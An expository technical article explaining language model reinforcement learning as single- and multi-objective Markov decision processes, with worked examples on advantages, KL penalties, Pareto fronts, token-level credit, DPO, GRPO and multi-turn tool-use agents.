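# Language model training as a multi-objective sequential decision process

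## Background: decision processes, language models and rewards with several parts

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or another program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. In the textbook version the reward is a single number, but developers typically want responses that are correct, short, safe and pleasant to read, and these aims can conflict. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each aim, so there is usually no longer a single best way for the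 agent to behave.

### Markov decision processes

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a finite Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, T, R, μ, γ). The table below explains each part using a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on fine-tuning, and the last two rows extend it.

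| Part | Meaning | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | The situations that can arise | The room temperature |
| A, actions | The choices open to the agent | Heater on, heater off |
| T, transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | How the room warms and cools |
| R, reward | The number that the agent receives for a step | 1 within two degrees of the target, otherwise 0 |
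| μ, starting distribution | The chance of each first state | The temperature at switch-on |
| γ, discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much comfort later counts against comfort now |

The process is called "Markov" because, under T, the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future.

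A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy for the thermostat is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. Suppose the heater adds three degrees per step, the room starts at 62°F, and an episode (one run from start to finish) lasts three steps. The temperature then goes to 65, 68 and 71, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ = 1, which causes no problems when episodes are finite, it is 2.

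A return describes a single run, while the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities. If a draught delays the warming by one step on half of all days, the return is 0.81 on those days and 1.71 on the others, so the value of the policy is (1.71 + 0.81) / 2 = 1.26.

Because values are single numbers here, any two policies can be ranked once the starting distribution is fixed. Roijers and colleagues also recall a classical theorem that, in discounted processes without a time limit, at least one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state. This guarantee does not generally hold when there is a second reward.

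### How developers train a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For every sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for each candidate next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the model produces that reply with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model itself as the policy. In its token-level formulation each token is an action, though many implementations treat the whole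 response as one action.

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers fit the next-token probabilities to a very large body of text. The resulting model mostly just continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly starts a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 but then drifts into fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to imitate the responses. Reinforcement learning follows, and it needs a score for every response the model writes. One source of scores is a reward model, a network trained on pairwise comparisons to give a higher score to the response people preferred. Another is an automatic checker, which compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece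 of code. Developers can also prompt a second language model to judge the responses.

The share of data used at each training stage has shifted over time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system behind what became the standard recipe, Lambert gives about 10,000 supervised examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, used around a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a final stage of roughly 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined automatic checks with preference reward models, so the same parameters were trained on quite different kinds of scores. Some newer recipes first train specialists for different domains and then distill them into one model, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia did for Nemotron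 3 Ultra.

### Policy gradients, advantages and the KL penalty

The training algorithm uses a policy gradient to update the model from scores. After the model produces a response, the algorithm computes the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely. It moves the parameters in that direction if the response scored well and in the opposite direction if it scored badly, and the size of the score determines the size of the step. Only the model's probabilities depend on the parameters, so the algorithm doesn't need to differentiate the score, which can come from a pass-or-fail test suite or a neural network.

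Whether a response did well or badly depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the model writes four responses to one prompt, and they score 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. All four scores are positive, so training on them directly would push up the probability of even the worst response whenever it was sampled. Subtracting the average, 0.425, gives +0.475, −0.025, −0.325 and −0.125, so only the best response is pushed up. These differences are called advantages, and they measure how much better an action or response did than a baseline. In the general theory, the baseline is the value of the state, which some algorithms estimate with a separate network. Others, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compare several responses to the same prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the response removes noise without changing the average update, because probabilities must sum to one, so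 a bonus given to every response alike favours none of them.

The KL penalty holds the model back. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns of over-optimisation, in which training exploits the proxy's errors. Developers therefore often subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

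The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. The coefficient β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from the reference. Suppose a model can give only two responses, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and the reference gives each half the time. Shifting to 90% and 10% raises the expected score from 0.65 to 0.85, a gain of 0.20, and the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so the shift is still a net gain, but at β = 1 the penalty is larger than the gain. According to Lambert, use of the penalty has declined with the shift to automatically checked rewards, and many recipes for reasoning models omit it.

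### Rewards with several parts

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a Markov decision process whose reward R is a vector with one component for each of d objectives, where d is at least two (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). The return is the sum of the reward vectors over an episode, and the value of a policy is the expected return vector.

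Vectors, unlike numbers, cannot always be ranked. One policy may do better than another on one objective and worse on a second, and the MOMDP does not specify which policy is preferable. Two vectors can still be compared when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable vectors that no attainable vector dominates.

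For example, a user sends one prompt, and the model can give four responses. A scorer rates each response from 0 to 1 on correctness and on brevity.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Response A is thorough and long, C is terse and mostly wrong, and B and D lie in between. B dominates D because it scores 0.1 higher on both correctness and brevity. None of A, B and C dominates another. Going from A to B loses 0.5 in correctness and gains 0.3 in brevity, going from B to C loses 0.3 in correctness and gains 0.5 in brevity, and going from A to C loses 0.8 in correctness and gains 0.8 in brevity. If the choice is among single responses, the Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and C. Without B, D would also be on the front, because A is less brief than D and C is less correct. A policy can also choose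 between responses at random. Its value is then an average of their vectors, which widens the range of attainable values.

The correctness column holds the four scores from the advantage calculation above. The same subtraction on the brevity column gives C an advantage of +0.475 and A an advantage of −0.325, so both signs are reversed. An update for correctness therefore makes A more likely and C less likely, while an update for brevity does the opposite.

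Anyone who prefers more of each objective to less can discard D without setting priorities among the objectives. Choosing among A, B and C requires a view on how much correctness a given amount of brevity is worth. Rules that express such a view by turning a vector into one number are called scalarisations, and the most familiar is the weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues argue for using knowledge of the user's priorities as early as possible, because the full front can be very large and may contain many policies that a particular user would never pick.

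Researchers often want to compare whole sets of solutions, for instance the policies that two training methods produce. The customary measure is hypervolume: the area (with more than two objectives, the volume) that a set dominates, counted from a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), each response covers a rectangle from the origin to its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area of the rectangles together, with overlaps counted once. Cutting that shape into vertical strips along the correctness axis gives:

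- from 0 to 0.1, where C sets the height: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- from 0.1 to 0.4, where B sets it: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- from 0.4 to 0.9, where A sets it: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The total is 0.26. D adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's.

Hypervolume is hard to interpret, and Hayes and colleagues recommend other measures that are closer to what users gain from a set of solutions. One weakness is that the reference point is arbitrary. Removing B from the example lowers the hypervolume by 0.09, about a third of the total. If the reference point is (−1, −1) instead, the same three responses have a hypervolume of 3.06, and 0.09 is only 3% of it. If the reference point is (0.1, 0.1), the rectangles of A and C have no area and B accounts for the whole hypervolume. A hypervolume figure therefore means very little without its reference point, and even with it, readers can't tell from the figure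 whether the extra area lies anywhere a user would care about.

### Where the framework comes from

Research on multi-objective decision processes predates language model chatbots by decades. Hayes and colleagues cite theoretical results from 1980 and 1982, and describe applications to reservoirs, wind farms and medical treatment. The 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues gave a scattered literature a common vocabulary. It also explained why one might not simply combine the objectives into a single reward and use ordinary methods. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had argued for a single reward in his reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal captures everything we mean by goals.

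Roijers and colleagues replied with cases where combining the objectives into a scalar reward fails or happens at the wrong time. The weights may be unknown until after training, as when they depend on a market price that changes daily. People may find it hard to state weights in advance but easy to choose among finished alternatives. And if the right rule is not linear, combining the objectives can make returns non-additive, which breaks an assumption of standard algorithms. The conversion is still straightforward when the weights are known and fixed and the rule is linear. Eight years later, Hayes and colleagues added the practical objection that engineers who adjust a scalar reward until the behaviour looks acceptable are following "a semi-blind manual process" and end up making trade-offs that the people affected should make.

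Language model researchers began using the framework seriously in 2023 and 2024. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early examples. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on combinations of separate rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, while a system by Haoxiang Wang and colleagues traded off 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. Most work in the older literature considers two to four objectives, and most algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that systematic benchmarks of these methods on language models were particularly lacking, and noted that many language tasks have several objectives that researchers measure afterwards but never train on. Formal descriptions also still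 use a single reward by default. In the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues, the table matching the parts of an MDP to text generation gives the reward as a scalar.

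## States, actions and transitions when a model writes one response

The definition of a Markov decision process leaves open what counts as a state or an action. For a language model, an action can be a single token, the whole response, or something in between. The first two choices are equivalent in one important sense, but only the first lets a training algorithm assign credit or blame to individual tokens.

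### The token-level process

Let x be a prompt and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the response. At step t, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, (x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), and the action is the next token, y_t. The model chooses from its whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Yang and colleagues describe decoders that block any token that would break a required format, which leaves fewer actions in some states. The transition appends the chosen token to the text with probability 1. The episode ends when the model picks an end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, add an absorbing state after the end marker, where no further reward arrives, so that long and short responses fit the same definition.

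Suppose the prompt in the running example is "Why is the sky blue?" and response C, the terse and mostly wrong one, is "Ocean reflection". If each word is one token, the model writes C in three steps, counting the end marker. Responses A and B begin with "Sunlight", and C and D begin with "Ocean". Suppose the model chooses either first word with equal probability. Its second token then selects one of the two remaining responses, again with equal probability, and every later token is certain.

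| Step | State | Action | Probability | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why is the sky blue? | Ocean | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Why is the sky blue? Ocean | reflection | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Why is the sky blue? Ocean reflection | end marker | 1 | 0.1 |

The model writes each of A, B, C and D with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The scorer evaluates only finished text, so the whole reward comes with the last action. Rewards are usually given this way, but not always.

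When a model writes a single response, the only randomness comes from drawing the prompt and sampling tokens from the policy. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, whereas a draught could change the thermostat's next temperature whatever the heater did. Transitions become random once a user or a tool can reply. Developers also know the transition rule in advance, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025) contrast with Atari games and robotics in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Software can return to any partial response and continue it differently.

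Every state contains the full history, because each action appends to the state and deletes nothing. Only one sequence of actions therefore leads from a prompt to a given partial response, whereas a room can reach 68°F by warming or by cooling. The states that follow a prompt form a tree, and each complete response is a path from the root to a leaf. The Markov property holds automatically, because the state includes everything the model has written.

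The state also gives the time step, which is the number of tokens after the prompt. Because of the length limit, the best next token may depend on how many tokens remain. In processes with a fixed horizon, the optimal policy generally changes over time. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) note in *ShiQ* that here "the state contains the time information", so a policy that depends only on the current state is enough.

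The drawback is the number of states. With 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible texts after three steps, so any estimate of a state's value has to come from a network that generalises. Some systems do not keep the full history. PENCIL, one of the systems Yang and colleagues cover, erases intermediate reasoning as the model generates. Different histories can then lead to the same state, so the states no longer form a tree.

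### The whole response as one action

In the response-level process, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both processes. A process with one decision per episode is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The prompt is the context, and each possible response is an arm with its own reward.

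If the reward arrives only at the end and there is no discounting, the two processes have the same expected reward. In the token-level process, the probability of a path is the product of the policy's token probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are all 1, which leaves the product of the token probabilities, π(y | x). This is also the probability with which the response-level policy picks y. The return along the path is the final score R(x, y), because every earlier reward is zero. For a given prompt, both processes therefore have the expected reward

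J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

and averaging over prompts preserves the equality. In the example, the expected correctness is 0.425 either way, the average of the four scores. Nothing in the argument requires R to be a single number, so it covers correctness and brevity together, one component at a time.

The basic policy gradient is also the same. Differentiating J, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives the response-level formula:

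∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this equals

∇J = E[ R(x, y) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ]

The token-level formula multiplies each token's gradient by the return from that token onward. With a single reward at the end, that return is R(x, y) at every step, so the two formulas contain the same terms and are equal for each sampled response as well as on average.

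### Where the two processes differ

The token-level process has states in the middle of a response, and these states have values too. In the example, the expected correctness is 0.425 before the first token, (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65 after "Sunlight", and (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2 after "Ocean". A token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. For the last token, the actual score replaces the value after it.

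| Response | Advantage of the whole response | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.475 | +0.225 | +0.25 |
| B | −0.025 | +0.225 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.325 | −0.225 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.125 | −0.225 | +0.1 |

The token advantages in each row add up to the advantage of the whole response because the intermediate values cancel. A GRPO-style update that omits GRPO's division by standard deviation gives every token of B the same advantage, −0.025. It therefore slightly penalizes "Sunlight", even though "Sunlight" is the better opening.

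Such errors average out. For example, increasing a parameter that raises the log-odds of "Sunlight" over "Ocean" changes the log-probability of the first token at a rate of +0.5 if that token is "Sunlight" and −0.5 if it is "Ocean". Multiplying these rates by the whole-response advantages gives contributions of 0.2375, −0.0125, 0.1625 and 0.0625 from A, B, C and D, with a mean of 0.1125. With the token advantages, all four responses contribute exactly 0.1125. The mean update is the same in both cases, but the token advantages remove the noise from what happened after the first token. A response of several thousand tokens has much more of this noise.

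The example uses exact values, but real training has to estimate them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, typically trains a second network to do this. Han and Hu note that the values of partial responses are often difficult to estimate, and GRPO avoids the problem by using only one baseline per prompt. A poor value network can also bias the update if the algorithm uses the network's estimates in place of actual outcomes.

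Rewards for individual tokens give the learner new information. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the bandit view allows no feedback on the selection of single tokens, and Clavier and colleagues add that bandit methods cannot use such feedback even when it exists. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, show how much this feedback could help. With A possible tokens and responses of H tokens, finding the best response from whole-response scores alone can require trying all A^H of them. They compare this with a learner that sees a score for each token, equal to the token's log-probability under a strong model. If the strong model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), then A^(ξ+1) trials are enough when ξ + 1 is below H. In their illustration, with two possible tokens, three steps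 and ξ = 1, this reduces eight trials to four. Treating tokens as actions would not reduce the number of trials without this richer feedback.

KL penalties show a similar pattern. In common PPO implementations, each token incurs a penalty of β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)), where s_t is the state and π_ref the reference model, and the response's score is added at the last token. These penalties sum to the whole-response penalty, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so the expected total is the same in both processes. Suppose the reference opens with "Ocean" only a quarter of the time and otherwise agrees with the policy. Response C then incurs a penalty of β log 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, all on the first token. A token-level update ignores this earlier penalty when updating "reflection", whereas a response-level update applies it to every token. According to Lambert, many PPO implementations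 fold the KL penalty into the reward before computing advantages, while many GRPO implementations add a separate per-token term to the loss.

The equivalence of the gradients also assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Software often samples instead from a slightly older copy, or from one that computes slightly different probabilities. Algorithms correct for this with an importance ratio, the current policy's probability divided by the sampling policy's. For a whole response, the ratio is the product of the token ratios. If every token ratio were 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 21,000. Han and Hu explain that the product gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, but a few samples can dominate it. Separate token ratios vary much less, but they correct only for the choice of action in each state, not for how often the sampling policy reaches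 each state. On average, they give the gradient of a substitute objective, which is close to the real one only while the two policies are close.

### Sentences and reasoning steps as actions

An action can also be a unit between a token and a full response, such as a sentence or a reasoning step. One way to define these actions is to split the response at fixed boundaries, such as line breaks. The state is then the prompt plus the finished segments, and the transition appends the next segment. The probability of a segment is the product of its token probabilities, so the equivalence proof still applies. A solution with 600 tokens in 12 steps can be treated as 600 decisions, 12 decisions or one decision without changing its expected reward.

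Treating steps rather than tokens as actions changes where the algorithm can apply a baseline or a score. A value network then evaluates complete steps rather than partial words. Process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, fit this description. However, no network can list the probabilities of all possible sentences, so the model still generates tokens and the algorithm groups them into steps afterwards.

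*ArCHer* (2024) defines actions at two levels. The upper level treats each utterance in a conversation as one action and trains a critic to value it. The lower level treats each token as an action, and its only reward is the critic's score at the end of the utterance. The paper also constructs a single token-level process that spans all the utterances, and shows that any token-by-token policy has the same value in this process as in the utterance-level one. A more radical option replaces tokens with compact learned codes, which a second model turns into text. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have tested this only on moderately sized models.

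### Imitation and preferences in the same terms

In this framework, supervised fine-tuning is imitation of demonstrated actions. If a person answers the sky question with "Sunlight scatters", the demonstration supplies three states, each paired with the action the person took: "Sunlight" after the prompt, "scatters" after "Sunlight", and then the end marker. Training maximises the sum of log π(action | state) over such pairs. Sun and van der Schaar call this behaviour cloning and trace it to work from 1988 on a vehicle that learned from human driving. The gradient is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every response, except that the demonstrator wrote the responses. The model therefore trains only on states that the demonstrator reached and gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

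Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). In the standard model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The β log Z(x) term is the same for both responses and cancels, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

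The original derivation treats the response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same method in the token-level process. Their central equation, for an action a that leads from state s to state s′, is

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where r is the token reward and V* is the best achievable value, KL costs included. Over a full response the values cancel, as they did in the table of advantages, except for V* at the prompt. Both responses share that term, so it drops out of the comparison. Training on whole responses thus defines a score for each token as well.

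In the running example, with β = 1 and the original policy as reference, the optimal policy raises the probability of "Sunlight" from 0.5 to about 0.62, which gives that token a score of +0.21. After "Sunlight", it lowers the probability of B's second token from 0.5 to about 0.38, which gives a score of −0.28. Scores for complete responses were therefore enough to assign positive credit to B's opening and negative credit to its continuation.

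Rafailov and colleagues also prove that policies can represent any token-level reward in this way, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Their evidence that training finds useful token scores is weaker. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores changed markedly at the errors and little elsewhere. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. In a second test, a search that kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step improved win rates by 10–15% over plain decoding, but wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates.

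*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that preferences over whole sequences do not model preferences over partial ones. The proof does not answer this objection. In the example, the scores of all four responses fully determine the token scores, but real data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the other scores depend on how the network generalises. Results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that the token scores are still useful. They extracted the scores from a DPO-trained model and used them as rewards for PPO, which beat PPO with ordinary rewards by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality.

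### Is it only filtered supervised training?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the sequential description adds little in practice. They point out that the GRPO training of DeepSeek R1 and similar models assumes that states are just concatenated actions and that the final reward is split evenly over all tokens. They say these two assumptions together reduce the process to a bandit, and GRPO to a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered responses.

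The derivation starts from the GRPO objective and drops the KL penalty. It assumes that the importance ratios stay within GRPO's clipping range, so clipping has no effect. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so it can be factored out of the sum over tokens. The reward is binary, so all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage. If one response in five is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives advantages of +2 and −0.5. The resulting update raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones, with weights that depend on the success rate.

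A comparison with equal fixed weights tested whether those weights matter. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The models sampled five responses per problem. The table gives test accuracy in percent for two small Qwen2.5 models.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
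|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

On GSM8K, the filtered method with both kinds of response scores within two points of GRPO. The same is true on two larger models, where PPO scored slightly below GRPO despite its learned values for partial responses. On Countdown, the 1.5B model shows a gap of 5.5 points. This is hard to attribute to the choice of test problems, since there are about 1,000 of them and the standard error of such a difference is near two points. Llama-3.2-3B was also trained on GSM8K and then tested on MATH-500, a different mathematics test, where it scored 34.0% after GRPO and 49.4% after the filtered method.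 Samineni and colleagues call this "slightly higher", but a gap of 15 points is poor evidence that the methods are interchangeable.

The theoretical claim is also too broad. Concatenated states do not by themselves rule out step-by-step credit, because the token advantages for "Sunlight" and "Ocean" came from such states. The even split discards that credit. Calling the filtered method supervised is also debatable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning never lowers the probability of a bad response, and the filtered method keeps GRPO's fresh sampling, importance ratios and clipping. One could just as well call it a policy gradient with fixed weights. The empirical finding is more interesting. On problems with a right answer, a correct-or-incorrect label often works about as well as a carefully computed advantage.

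### Why responses grow longer

DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the growing length of R1's responses during training as a sign of improved reasoning. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute it to GRPO dividing each response's contribution by its length, which reduces the penalty per token for long incorrect responses. With an advantage of −0.5, each token gets −0.005 in a 100-token response, but only −0.001 in a 500-token response. For correct responses, the division favors short ones, which get more reinforcement per token.

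As the 1.5B model trained on Countdown, incorrect responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. Training on correct responses alone produced no such growth. These results fit the explanation, but they come from a small model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so they do not establish what happened in R1.

The length bias comes from dividing the advantage by the response's length. Giving every token equal credit is not enough to cause it. By the equivalence proof, giving every token the same undivided advantage yields the exact gradient of expected reward, and expected reward does not favour the longer of two equally scored responses. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Han and Hu show that the resulting estimate differs from an unbiased one only by a constant factor,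 which is 0.8 for groups of five and in practice becomes part of the step size.

### How much depends on the simplifications

Among the derivation's three simplifications, the assumption that clipping is inactive has the most direct evidence against it. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B vision-language model on multimodal mathematics problems and found that clipping affected only about 1% of the ratios, yet runs with and without it differed markedly. Without clipping, plain policy-gradient training collapsed into trivial outputs that earned the formatting reward but contained no reasoning. This is stronger evidence against the simplified formula than against the experiments of Samineni and colleagues, which kept clipping.

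Dropping the KL penalty mattered less, but it still raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on Countdown by 4.7 points, even though the penalty's coefficient had been only 0.001.

The simplification that matters most for training on several objectives is the binary reward. The correctness scores of A, B, C and D are graded, so they produce four different advantages, and the update becomes a weighted sum over responses that doesn't cleanly divide them into accepted and rejected. Adding brevity as an objective makes a filter even harder to define, because A is the best response on one objective and the worst on the other.

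## Conversations and tool use as decision processes

Once a user or a tool can reply, the model's tokens no longer determine the next state on their own. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel the lamp they ordered. The assistant searches the order database, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next response. The search may return one lamp order, two, or an error message, so the same action can lead to different states.

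Some actions are also irreversible. Software can rewind a partial response, but it cannot unsend a message that a customer has read. This is one reason to train with simulated users and copies of databases.

### Turns, histories and hidden facts

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such exchanges as a turn-level Markov decision process, (S, A, P, R, γ), where P corresponds to T in the earlier notation.

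| Part | Meaning at the level of turns | Lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | The history: the prompt and all responses and replies so far | The request and the search result |
| A, actions | One complete response | A search, a cancellation, a message |
| P, transition probabilities | The chance of each reply, which extends the history | What the database or customer sends back |
| R, reward | The score for one turn | A penalty for each tool call |
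| γ, discount factor | The weight of later turns | 1, if later turns count fully |

The table includes the environment's reply in the transition because the policy does not choose it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) do the same in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, while Wei and colleagues include the reply in the action.

Some relevant facts never appear in the history. If the account lists a desk lamp and a floor lamp, only the customer knows which one to cancel. A process in which the agent cannot see the full state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds a set O of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each hidden state.

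A POMDP can be turned back into an ordinary decision process by treating the history as the state. If s is the hidden state and h the history, the chance of reply o after action a is

P(o | h, a) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(o | s, a)

The sum removes s, so the chance of the next reply depends only on the history and the action. If half of all customers with two lamps want to cancel the desk lamp, a guess is right with probability 0.5. If the customer had complained about the desk lamp earlier in the conversation, the probability that they want to cancel it would be close to 1. The conversion requires the complete history. If the software drops old turns to save space, two different conversations can give the model the same input, and the Markov property fails.

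Hidden facts can still help during training. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, describes Meta's SWEET-RL method, which uses a "privileged" critic, a value network that receives information the policy lacks.

### Three turns scored on three objectives

Suppose the assistant has three turns and the customer wants to cancel the desk lamp. The reward vector is (success, calls, safety). Success is 1 at the end if the assistant has cancelled the right order. Each tool call adds −1 to the calls component, and cancelling an order that the customer wanted to keep adds −1 to the safety component. In turn 1 the assistant always searches the orders and finds both lamps. It can then check the customer's earlier messages or guess.

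| Turn | Checking | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search orders: (0, −1, 0) | Search orders: (0, −1, 0) | Search orders: (0, −1, 0) |
| 2 | Search messages: (0, −1, 0) | Cancel desk lamp: (0, −1, 0) | Cancel floor lamp: (0, −1, −1) |
| 3 | Cancel desk lamp: (1, −1, 0) | Confirm: (1, 0, 0) | Apologise: (0, 0, 0) |
| Return, γ = 1 | (1, −3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (0, −2, −1) |

A policy that always checks has the value (1, −3, 0), and one that always guesses has (0.5, −2, −0.5). Neither dominates the other, because checking takes one more call but provides information that raises expected success and safety by 0.5 each. Among finished trajectories, however, a correct guess dominates checking because it achieves the same result with one fewer call, so ranking trajectories by their outcomes can reward lucky guesses.

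Published systems also use reward vectors, though often with one vector for the whole trajectory. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao et al., 2026) trains a search agent on three rewards. The main reward measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent also gets 0.1 for averaging more than two queries per search step, and 0.1 if its notes on the results contain the correct answer. It gets these bonuses only if its answer overlaps with the correct one, so searching a lot cannot make up for a completely wrong answer. Without the bonus for notes, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but rose slightly on the Bamboogle question set, from 37.1% to 37.9%.

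### Tokens within turns, and the mask

Each turn consists of many token decisions. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the response in turn k as y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,L_k} and place the turn's reward on the last of these tokens. The next decision is the first token of the following response. The model reads the user's or tool's reply between the two responses but does not choose its tokens.

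With H_k for the context at turn k and a_k for the complete response, the probability of an exchange τ, given its opening context, is

P(τ) = Π_k [ Π_j π(y_{k,j} | H_k, y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,j−1}) ] × P(o_{k+1} | H_k, a_k)

The policy gradient uses the derivative of log P(τ) with respect to the model's parameters. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the terms for the model's own tokens depend on those parameters. The environment's terms have zero derivative, so developers can "mask" the environment's tokens, setting their contribution to the update to zero, and the gradient remains exact.

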